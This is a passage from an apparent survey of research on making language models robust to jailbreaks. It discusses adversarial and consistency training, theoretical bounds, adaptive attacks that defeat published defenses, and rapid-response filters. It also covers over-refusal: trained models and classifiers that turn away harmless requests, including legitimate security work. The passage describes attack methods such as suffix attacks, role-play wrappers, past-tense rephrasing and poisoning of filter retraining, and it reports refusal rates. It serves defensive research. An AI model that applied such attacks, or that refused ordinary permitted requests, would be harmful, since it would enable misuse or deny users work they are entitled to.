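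*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tested how well two attacks preserve meaning when they swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. One swap turned a film review's "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike". People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, and the two attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the paper's threshold of 4. When the team tightened one attack's rules on meaning and grammar, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Training on examples from the original attack lowered the classifier's accuracy, while training on the stricter examples did not, as one would expect if many of the original examples had the wrong label.

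For jailbreaks, a developer can avoid much of this difficulty by changing the goal. Hu and colleagues treat a prompt as a possible trigger for harmful output, so its meaning need not stay the same. They define the distribution that matters for training as

$$\tilde q(x,y)=q\big(x,y\mid h(y)=1\big),$$

where $q$ is the distribution of prompts $x$ and answers $y$ in natural language, and $h(y)=1$ means that the answer is harmful. If a rewriting turns one harmful request into another, the model should still refuse. Refusal is therefore a suitable response to every jailbreak, whereas no single category is right for every altered picture. The closest equivalent for images is a classifier that may decline to answer. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, mention defenses of this kind, which abstain on some inputs to cope with stronger attacks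 than those in training.

But a useful model still has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and rewriting a request can change which kind it is. For example, putting a harmful request in the past tense may turn it into an ordinary question about history. Preserving the label is therefore a problem again for requests near the border between harmful and harmless.

One response is to alter requests only in ways that keep their intent. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) calls jailbreaking "a failure of invariance", because the harmful intent stays the same and only the wording changes. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues took harmful requests that a model refused, wrapped them in jailbreak text such as a role-play scenario, and trained the model to respond to the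 wrapped request as it had to the plain one. AugMix's penalty on differing predictions is based on the same idea.

The method cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test collection. The test mixed familiar and new kinds of jailbreak, so the figure does not show how well the protection generalized to new kinds. The trained model also answered substantially fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. All the training pairs contained harmful requests, so the model may partly have learned to refuse anything in a wrapper. Irpan and colleagues expect adding suitable harmless examples to help. They also point out that the method assumes the response to the plain request is good. If it isn't, the method could make a model consistently unsafe.

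Scoring also differs, because testers know the correct label of a picture before the test, but a person or program has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) describes a program that counted a clear refusal as a successful jailbreak because the refusal contained no standard phrase, and a language model judge that counted an off-topic reply as a success. Such errors can also affect training when a judge selects the training prompts, as in DAT.

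### How similar are two prompts?

Mintun and colleagues could relate a classifier's errors to the distance between training and test distortions. Images have several usable distances, including the total change in pixel values and estimates of how different two pictures look to a person. The simplest distances for text are much less informative. In their theory of suffix attacks, Fu and colleagues represent each token as a list of zeros with a single 1, which makes any two different tokens $\sqrt2$ apart. By this measure, "summer" is as far from "summertime" as from "winter" (if each is one token). Counting changed letters has a similar weakness. In an example from Morris and colleagues, comparing someone to a winter's day instead of a summer's day changes the meaning with only a small edit, while a good paraphrase may change nearly every word.

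Researchers therefore often compare the meaning of two texts by embedding similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors that a separate model assigns to them. The synonym attacks already set minimum similarities, but Morris and colleagues had to raise them considerably before people agreed that the meaning was the same. A threshold that works for film reviews may also fail for harmful requests.

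The past-tense requests suggest that even a perfect measure of meaning might not predict which jailbreaks a defense will stop. Distances inside the model, like those Mintun and colleagues used for images, may be more useful. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) compares a model's last-layer activations just before it answers differently worded versions of the same question. Training the model to answer these versions consistently made the activations more similar on 10 of 11 datasets, with an average gain of 0.040 in cosine similarity. On four datasets where the researchers could check, the model still kept different kinds of question apart, so it had not simply started to represent all questions alike.

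There is also some evidence that internal similarity matters for jailbreaks. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* studied 33 attacks on 20 open models and found that a jailbreak was more likely to carry over between models that represent harmless prompts similarly. But a developer needs to compare prompts rather than models. A closer equivalent of Mintun and colleagues' experiment would measure the internal distance from each held-out attack to the nearest training prompt and check whether that distance predicts the attack's success.

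### When protection extends to a larger set

Dai and colleagues give a condition under which robustness to one perturbation set limits the loss on a larger one. Let $S(x)$ be the alterations of an input $x$ that the developer trains against, and let $T(x)$ be a larger set that contains them all. The classifier has two parts, a feature extractor $h$ and a final classifier $g$, so its output is $g(h(x))$. The variation of the features over a set $N$ is

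$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert\Big],$$

which is the greatest distance between the features of two allowed alterations, averaged over inputs. If $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the average worst-case losses on the two sets, a limit on the gap between them follows in three steps:

1. The unaltered input belongs to $S(x)$, so the worst loss on $S(x)$ is at least the loss on $x$ itself.
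2. Let $x^*$ be the worst input in $T(x)$. The loss on $x^*$ exceeds the loss on $x$ by at most $\rho\sigma\lVert h(x^*)-h(x)\rVert$, where $\sigma$ limits how fast the output can change with the features and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with the output.
3. Both inputs belong to $T(x)$, so the distance between their features is no greater than the maximum in the definition of variation. Averaging over inputs gives

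$$L_T-L_S\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

A developer who doesn't know $T$ cannot compute $V(h,T)$. Dai and colleagues therefore require an "expansion function" $s$, an increasing function that approaches zero as its input does and satisfies $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$ for every feature extractor $h$ the model could learn. If such a function exists, making the features vary less over the training set $S$ also lowers the upper limit on how much they vary over the larger set $T$.

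An expansion function does not always exist. If $S(x)$ contains only the unaltered input, the variation over $S$ is zero however much the features vary outside $S(x)$. Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists between common pixel limits for linear feature extractors that do not stretch some directions vastly more than others. They have no such proof for neural networks, but they measured the variation in 315 saved versions of a small image classifier. In all four pairs of sets they tried, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the larger set's variation.

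Dai and colleagues also added a penalty on $V(h,S)$ to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with training on small L2 changes, the penalty raised accuracy from 0.8% to 34.4% under an attack that bends the picture, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. With L-infinity training, the penalty raised accuracy under this attack by less, from 4.4% to 18.6%, and lowered clean accuracy more, from 82.8% to 72.9%. They acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and may predict the actual loss poorly.

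### Can anyone check this condition for prompts?

The closest result for language models is Fu and colleagues' bound on suffix length, which covers only a simplified model and one type of attack. They also ran experiments with GCQ, a suffix attack not used in training. The correlation between the attack's success and the ratio in their theory was about 0.7 on three models but zero on Llama-3 8B.

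For a model trained with CAT, a gradient search could estimate the variation over the set of changes to the token vectors used in training. The larger set is harder to define. If it contained every possible prompt, its variation would be the distance between the two prompts that the model represents most differently, and only a model that represents all prompts alike would have low variation. The set therefore has to be limited to rewritings of the same request, and someone has to decide which rewritings keep the request's meaning.

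A developer could measure how much variation a fixed collection of known rewritings causes in many models' features, as Dai and colleagues did for images. This would provide evidence about those rewritings but no guarantee about a new kind. If a model learns to ignore anything added after a request, for example, suffixes will cause no variation in its features, but a change of tense might still cause a lot. Low variation over suffixes guarantees low variation over rephrasings only if something in the model links the two. This is a theoretical reason to start the search from varied prompts, as MixAT and DAT do.

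Some text defenses come with proofs, but only for narrow sets of attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited six defenses that check or alter prompts without retraining the model. One of them, Erase-and-Check, removes up to $d$ tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If an attacker has added a suffix of at most $d$ tokens, one of these versions is the plain harmful request, so the defense catches such attacks at least as often as the filter catches plain requests. The proof does not cover fluent jailbreaks, because they have no separate suffix to remove. In the audit, changing the number of erased tokens made no difference to their success rate.

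Low variation may not even be necessary, since a model can represent a jailbreak very differently from the plain request and still refuse both. Irpan and colleagues also trained models to have similar activations for plain and wrapped requests, which resembles Dai and colleagues' penalty without the search for the worst pair. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, jailbreaks still succeeded 38.1% of the time on average after this training, compared with 5.7% after training on responses, though the activation-trained model answered more of the harmless requests (88.3% compared with 75.5%). The comparison is an imperfect test of the theory, because the activation training covered only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. But in a related experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, training on responses improved the model's behavior while its activations for the two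 prompts moved further apart.

### Are any jailbreaks average-case?

Fog does not choose the picture on which a classifier is weakest, but people choose jailbreaks because they work. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly separates a model's stability under small changes to a prompt from its robustness to attack, which it defines as

$$1-\sup_{a\in\mathfrak A}\mathrm{Risk}(a,f),$$

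where $\mathfrak A$ is the set of allowed attacks on model $f$, and the supremum (sup) is in effect the risk from the worst of them. If one attack always works, robustness is zero, however stable the model is otherwise. On this view, average-case results for image corruptions are of little use against jailbreaks.

However, many people who use jailbreaks do not search for the worst case. *Do Anything Now* (2023) found that jailbreak prompts typically appeared first on Reddit or Discord and then spread to other platforms, often as variants. They reached dedicated websites an average of 23 days later. Google's threat researchers likewise found a "handful" of low-effort attempts to misuse its Gemini models with publicly known jailbreaks, including one by an advanced hacking group, according to Computer Weekly. According to TechTarget, these attempts failed, and the researchers saw no original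 or persistent prompt attacks. Such reports include only the attempts that Google noticed, and skilled attackers have reason to hide. *Do Anything Now* found Discord users asking one another to keep their prompts off public platforms to avoid detection.

To simulate novice users, Piet and colleagues assumed that they pick a published jailbreak with a probability proportional to its net votes. If jailbreak $i$ has $v_i$ votes and works with probability $p_i$, a novice's chance of success is

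$$\frac{\sum_i v_i\,p_i}{\sum_i v_i}.$$

This is an average-case risk. Suppose one jailbreak has 90 votes, ten others have one vote each, and all of them work. Training the model to refuse the popular one would stop 90% of novice attempts, though the other ten would still work. But the votes would soon change, because Piet and colleagues' simulated experienced users choose whichever jailbreaks are gaining votes fastest and would move to one that still works. An average measured before a new defense is therefore less reliable for jailbreaks than for image corruptions, since fog does not become more common when a classifier learns to handle noise.

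Random changes to a prompt are a closer match to image corruptions. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* and found that random changes to the text of harmful requests made refusals less reliable, even though the changes weren't tailored to the model. Adversarial training gave some protection, but not against every strength of change. In Hu and colleagues' later tests, CAT and LAT completely stopped attacks that used random variation.

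Making each random change less likely to work also slows down an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt works independently with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so reducing $p$ from 1% to 0.01% raises the average from 100 attempts to 10,000. Average-case robustness is therefore useful when a service can limit or detect repeated attempts, but much less useful when an attacker can run the model privately.

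### Which image findings could carry over

The benefit of combining varied data with a search depends least on special features of images. It requires varied harmful prompts and some way to search around them, and both are available for language models. Protection could also decline as attacks become less similar to the training data, as it does with images. But developers cannot yet use this pattern to predict how well a defense will handle a particular new attack, because they have no tested measure of similarity for jailbreaks.

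Researchers should also be able to test the reversal between random and optimized distortions if they draw random rewritings and search for the worst one within the same set. The comparison of PAP-AT and R2D2 did not meet this condition.

Other image findings rely on features that text lacks. A pixel limit defines a set of changes that nearly always keep the label, but no similar limit covers fluent rewritings. Yin and colleagues' explanation of why adversarial training helps with noise but hurts with fog relies on spatial frequencies, which prompts do not have. Hu and colleagues' results loosely resemble this pattern, since CAT stopped random changes to the text but did little against fluent diffusion prompts. Without a shared cause, the resemblance could be a coincidence.

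Robustness also has different drawbacks for language models and image classifiers. A language model can always become safer by refusing more requests, so the accuracy losses measured on images are little help in predicting how many harmless requests a robust chatbot will turn away.

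## Harder tests and the cost in refused requests

Nearly every result so far comes from testing against a fixed list of attack methods, but real attackers can study a defense and adapt to it. Training a model to resist attacks can also make it refuse people who mean no harm, and attack success rates don't measure those refusals.

### What a list of attacks can show

Let $s_i(a)$ be 1 if attack $a$ gets a harmful answer to request $i$, and 0 otherwise. For a list $T$ of tested attacks and the larger set $\mathcal A$ of everything an attacker could try,

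$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in T}s_i(a)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in\mathcal A}s_i(a).$$

The left side is the any-attack success rate. Apart from chance variation between runs, adding an attack to the list can raise this rate but never lower it, so the measured rate is a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. The true rate can be much higher. MixAT's measured rate, for example, rose sharply once the tests included diffusion prompts. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) applies the same reasoning to prompt injection and recommends adapting existing attacks to each defense being tested.

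Held-out attacks are a good test of whether protection carries over to attacks absent from training, but their designers usually didn't know the defense. In an adaptive test, the attacker can query the defended model and revise the attack before the final attempt. Many of the tests described so far are partly adaptive, because GCG and PAIR search for prompts that work on the trained model. But both follow a standard procedure, and someone who understands a particular defense may find a better attack. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), most security evaluations of AI agents use a fixed attack strategy, and defenses typically do worse when the attacker can adapt.

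In earlier research on adversarial examples, adaptive attacks got past more than 50 published defenses, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). The paper predicted that outsiders would be less likely to retest defenses for language models because the work takes so much computation. Later that year, however, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections and found all of them vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

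### Why a failed search proves little

Researchers can tell that image classifiers are still not robust. Shah and colleagues note that after a decade of work and more than 9,000 papers, gradient descent still easily finds adversarial examples when the attacker has full access to the classifier. For text, they cite Nicholas Carlini's observation that it is unclear how to check whether a model has become robust, because finding adversarial prompts is a hard discrete search problem. If GCG finds no adversarial prompts, the model may be robust, or GCG may have missed prompts that work. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend combining robustness training with other safeguards, such as monitoring and restricted access.

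Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that automated searches are better than people at attacking image classifiers but still worse at jailbreaking. Trained attackers such as GPT-Red may have narrowed that gap since. *Position* also warns that if a defense filters answers with a model similar to the judge, the two will tend to miss the same harmful answers, so the defense can score almost perfectly without working well.

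Newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true in general, but they think most of the progress is in average-case robustness and very little in the worst case. AISI and FAR.AI found that jailbreaking models with their testers' methods now takes more work. That matters a great deal in practice, but it doesn't settle whether worst-case robustness has improved, because a better method could take less work.

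### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

An attack success rate means little without a count of wrongly refused requests. The survey of AI agents gives the example of a defense that stops 95% of attacks but flags 40% of legitimate behavior, which would be impractical. Most of the evaluations it covers don't report how often defenses flag legitimate behavior.

XSTest is the usual test of whether a language model refuses harmless requests. It contains 250 that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon. *XSTest* (2023) attributes most refusals of such requests to oversensitivity to particular words. The table shows the share of these requests that each model answered in *MIXAT*'s tests. PAP-AT trains on paraphrases alone, CAT searches around plain requests, and DualAT and MixAT combine the two approaches.

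| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 98.0% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| PAP-AT | 94.0% | 84.4% | 71.6% | 92.0% |
| CAT (retrained) | 50.0% | 48.4% | 52.4% | 42.0% |
| DualAT | 47.2% | 32.8% | not reported | not reported |
| MixAT | 74.0% | 40.0% | 40.4% | 47.2% |
| MixAT with suffixes | 56.4% | 47.6% | 46.8% | not reported |
| R2D2 | 33.6% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

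With 250 requests, each figure is uncertain by up to about 6 percentage points either way. Even so, models trained with a search refused far more harmless requests than models trained on paraphrases alone. MixAT did best on Zephyr-7B, which complied with 74.0% of the harmless requests, while the other three models refused more than half. The search seems to cause most of the extra refusals, because CAT used no paraphrases and its compliance was similar to or lower than MixAT's on two of the four models.

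The results in the DAT paper show a similar pattern. Hu and colleagues report an XSTest score of 0.66 for the undefended Llama3-8B, 0.54 after training on diverse prompts alone and 0.46 after DAT. CAT also scored 0.46, so starting DAT's search from diffusion prompts did not measurably lower the score further on this model. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, where the same undefended model answered 98.0%. The scoring also affects how large the loss looks. MixAT with suffixes scored about the same in both papers (47.6% and 0.456), but that is a loss of about 50 points from the undefended score in the table and about 20 from the one in the DAT paper.

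Measured over-refusal depends on which harmless requests are used. *MIXAT* also tested models on 40 simple questions phrased like the harmful test requests. On Zephyr-7B, the retrained CAT model answered 95.0% of these and R2D2 answered 30.0%. But CAT answered 50.0% of XSTest, so a developer who tested it only on the simple questions would have missed nearly all of its over-refusal.

### How this differs from lost accuracy on images

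The search also did the most harm in the image experiments, with losses of about 20 points on clean pictures. Those pictures were ordinary photographs, whereas XSTest consists entirely of borderline cases. MixAT lowered Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only from 60.8% to 59.1%. But the model's MT-Bench score for conversation fell from 73.3 to 55.6 out of 100, so the damage was not confined to borderline requests.

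XSTest scores are therefore a poor guide to how many refusals ordinary users would see. If 1% of a service's traffic resembled XSTest, a model that refused 60% of such requests would wrongly refuse 0.6% of all traffic. Comparing an XSTest score with the small increase in refusals of real traffic under Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers requires knowing how common borderline requests are.

People whose work falls near the border between harmless and harmful requests can be refused much more often. Anthropic explained in 2026 that its cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 have a "safety margin", within which they block requests that are probably harmless. The company made this margin wider than for earlier models, accepting more false alarms to be more confident of catching harmful requests. As a result, the classifiers may sometimes block activities that Anthropic wants to allow,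 such as log analysis and incident response. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post on the Cisco Talos security blog, argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper defenders during incidents, while attackers face no such restrictions.

### Comparing defenses at equal compliance

Suppose a jailbreak works 60% of the time on a model that answers 98% of XSTest. If the model starts refusing half of all requests at random, a single attempt works 30% of the time and the model answers only 49% of XSTest. The attack success rate has halved, although the model is no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

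Image defenses are usually measured by accuracy under attack, which can't exceed accuracy on clean pictures as long as the perturbation set includes the unaltered picture. A useless classifier therefore always gets a low score. For language models, attack success and compliance with harmless requests are separate numbers, and a developer can improve one at the expense of the other. A fair comparison requires adjusting the defenses until they answer the same share of harmless requests, then measuring which is harder to attack.

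A few published results happen to meet this condition. On Llama3-8B, MixAT with suffixes and the retrained CAT model have nearly equal compliance (47.6% and 48.4%), but their any-attack rates are 15% and 82.5%, so MixAT's advantage on those attacks is real. DAT and CAT have the same XSTest score on that model, so extra refusals of harmless requests do not explain DAT's lead on diffusion prompts.

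Other comparisons are less clear. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT scored 0.46 on XSTest and CAT scored 0.54, so some of DAT's lead on held-out attacks may come from refusing more requests. On Llama3-8B, the released LAT model answered 63.6% of XSTest prompts, compared with 40.0% for MixAT, but its any-attack rate was also higher, at 40% compared with 25%, so a developer could reasonably choose either.

Developers can also vary the strength of a defense and plot the whole trade-off. MixAT's training leaves the original parameters $W_0$ alone and adds a small correction $AB$, so the *MIXAT* researchers could scale the correction after training:

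$$W=W_0+\lambda AB.$$

Tests on Zephyr-7B used values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.5. Larger values lowered attack success, but above 1 the model became much less useful because it refused too many harmless requests. Values between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness. As $\lambda$ rose, attack success fell faster with MixAT than with CAT, while MixAT's usefulness stayed similar to or higher than CAT's.

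Hu and colleagues drew a similar curve for Llama3-8B by varying the number of search steps and the weight on staying close to the original model. DAT was more robust than CAT and MixAT at each level of XSTest compliance. But they measured robustness only against diffusion prompts, the kind of attack DAT trains on. A curve for held-out attacks would be much more informative.

Training a defense on the test also makes the comparison unfair. Circuit Breakers, which disrupts the internal representations behind harmful answers, scored 0.67 on XSTest, slightly above the undefended model. Hu and colleagues set that score aside because the method's training data included XSTest.

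### Answering new attacks quickly

If nobody can find all the successful attacks in advance, a developer might do better to respond quickly once one appears. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with a filter that checks prompts before they reach the language model:

1. A slower check of the model's answers identifies a jailbreak that has already worked.
2. Another language model writes variants of it in the same style, aimed at other harmful requests.
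3. The developer retrains the filter on the observed jailbreak, the variants and a collection of harmless requests.
4. The developer adjusts the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it was before.

The last step includes a comparison at roughly equal compliance. This is easier with a filter, which produces a score and lets the developer choose the cutoff.

Peng and colleagues used six jailbreak strategies against GPT-4o, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. After the filter had seen one example of each strategy, the average attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new requests using the same strategies and by 93.6% on unfamiliar variants of those strategies, such as a different code for disguising the request. The test did not include entirely new families of attack. The attacks also came from prepared sets, so the results do not show how well someone could attack the retrained filter after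 studying it.

The experiment also gives unusually clean evidence that varied training examples help. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average without any generated variants, and about 1.3% of the time with 1,000 attempts at generating variants for each strategy. Peng and colleagues kept the amount of training data equal by repeating examples when they had fewer variants, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less consistently.

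A simpler defense that blocked prompts matching automatically generated text patterns worked well on familiar attacks but lost much more of its benefit on the variants. The retrained filter hardly increased refusals of ordinary ChatGPT queries. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because its training included harmless queries from the same collection.

By May 2025, Anthropic had developed several rapid response options for its deployed safeguards, alongside rewards for people who report universal jailbreaks and monitoring of forums where jailbreaks circulate. Later research has tried to automate more of the process. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, trained a small filter to notice unfamiliar prompts by their internal representation $f(x)$. For each class $c$ (safe or unsafe), the filter computes

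$$d_c(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average representation of training prompts in that class and $\Sigma$ describes how the representations vary. If the prompt is far from both averages, the filter treats it as a new kind of attack and updates itself. It recognized 95.5% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks and needed a median of two updates to reach its best protection against each attack. Its F1 score on ordinary data stayed at about 85%. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful.)

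This kind of detection depends on new attacks looking unusual. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, found that AdaptiveGuard never reacted to two new categories of misinformation, because the prompts looked like ordinary traffic. Their own system runs in a commercial product from the Chinese company Sangfor. Staff confirm each new threat, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, and the system retrains a filter with 1.7 billion parameters. Each round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, which the example-writing models handled poorly.

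Ming and colleagues give detailed results for six of the threats, in the order in which the filter learned them. The scores are F1.

| Threat | Original filter | Just before training on it | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7% | 72.7% | 96.7% |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6% | 24.6% | 99.0% |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
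| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 60.0% | 98.6% |
| Role play | 84.1% | 87.3% | 98.4% |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0% | 68.7% | 97.0% |

Training on earlier threats improved the filter's score on a later one by only 3 to 11 points, while training on the later threat itself added 11 to 74. The filter became very good at each threat after training on it, but the growing variety of its training data did little to prepare it for the next. Sangfor's staff chose threats that were getting past the filter, which may partly explain this result. The protection did extend to three published attacks similar to the jailbreaks in the table, with F1 scores of 92% to 97%.

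Retraining did not make this filter block more requests. The share of harmless role-play prompts it wrongly blocked fell from 66.9% to 1.7% after it trained on both harmful and harmless role play. Its F1 on the full XSTest collection, which also includes harmful requests, rose from 79.7% to 82.7% over the six rounds. *DARWIN* (2026), which trains a filter continuously against an evolving attacker, reports that its filter caught 95.0% of unsafe content on average across nine benchmarks, but a filter that blocks too much could also achieve that figure.

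Even a quick response comes after the first successful attacks. If people use a new jailbreak $r$ times a day, roughly $r(t_d+t_r)$ attempts get through, where $t_d$ is the number of days before anyone notices it and $t_r$ is the number of days retraining takes. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours cover only $t_r$ and the time staff spend confirming the threat. Attackers can also target the retraining process, as *Rapid Poison* (2026) demonstrates for Rapid Response. Peng and colleagues think rapid response suits misuse in which each failure does little damage or an attacker needs a long series of answers. They warn that rapid response alone may not be enough where a single answer could cause severe harm.
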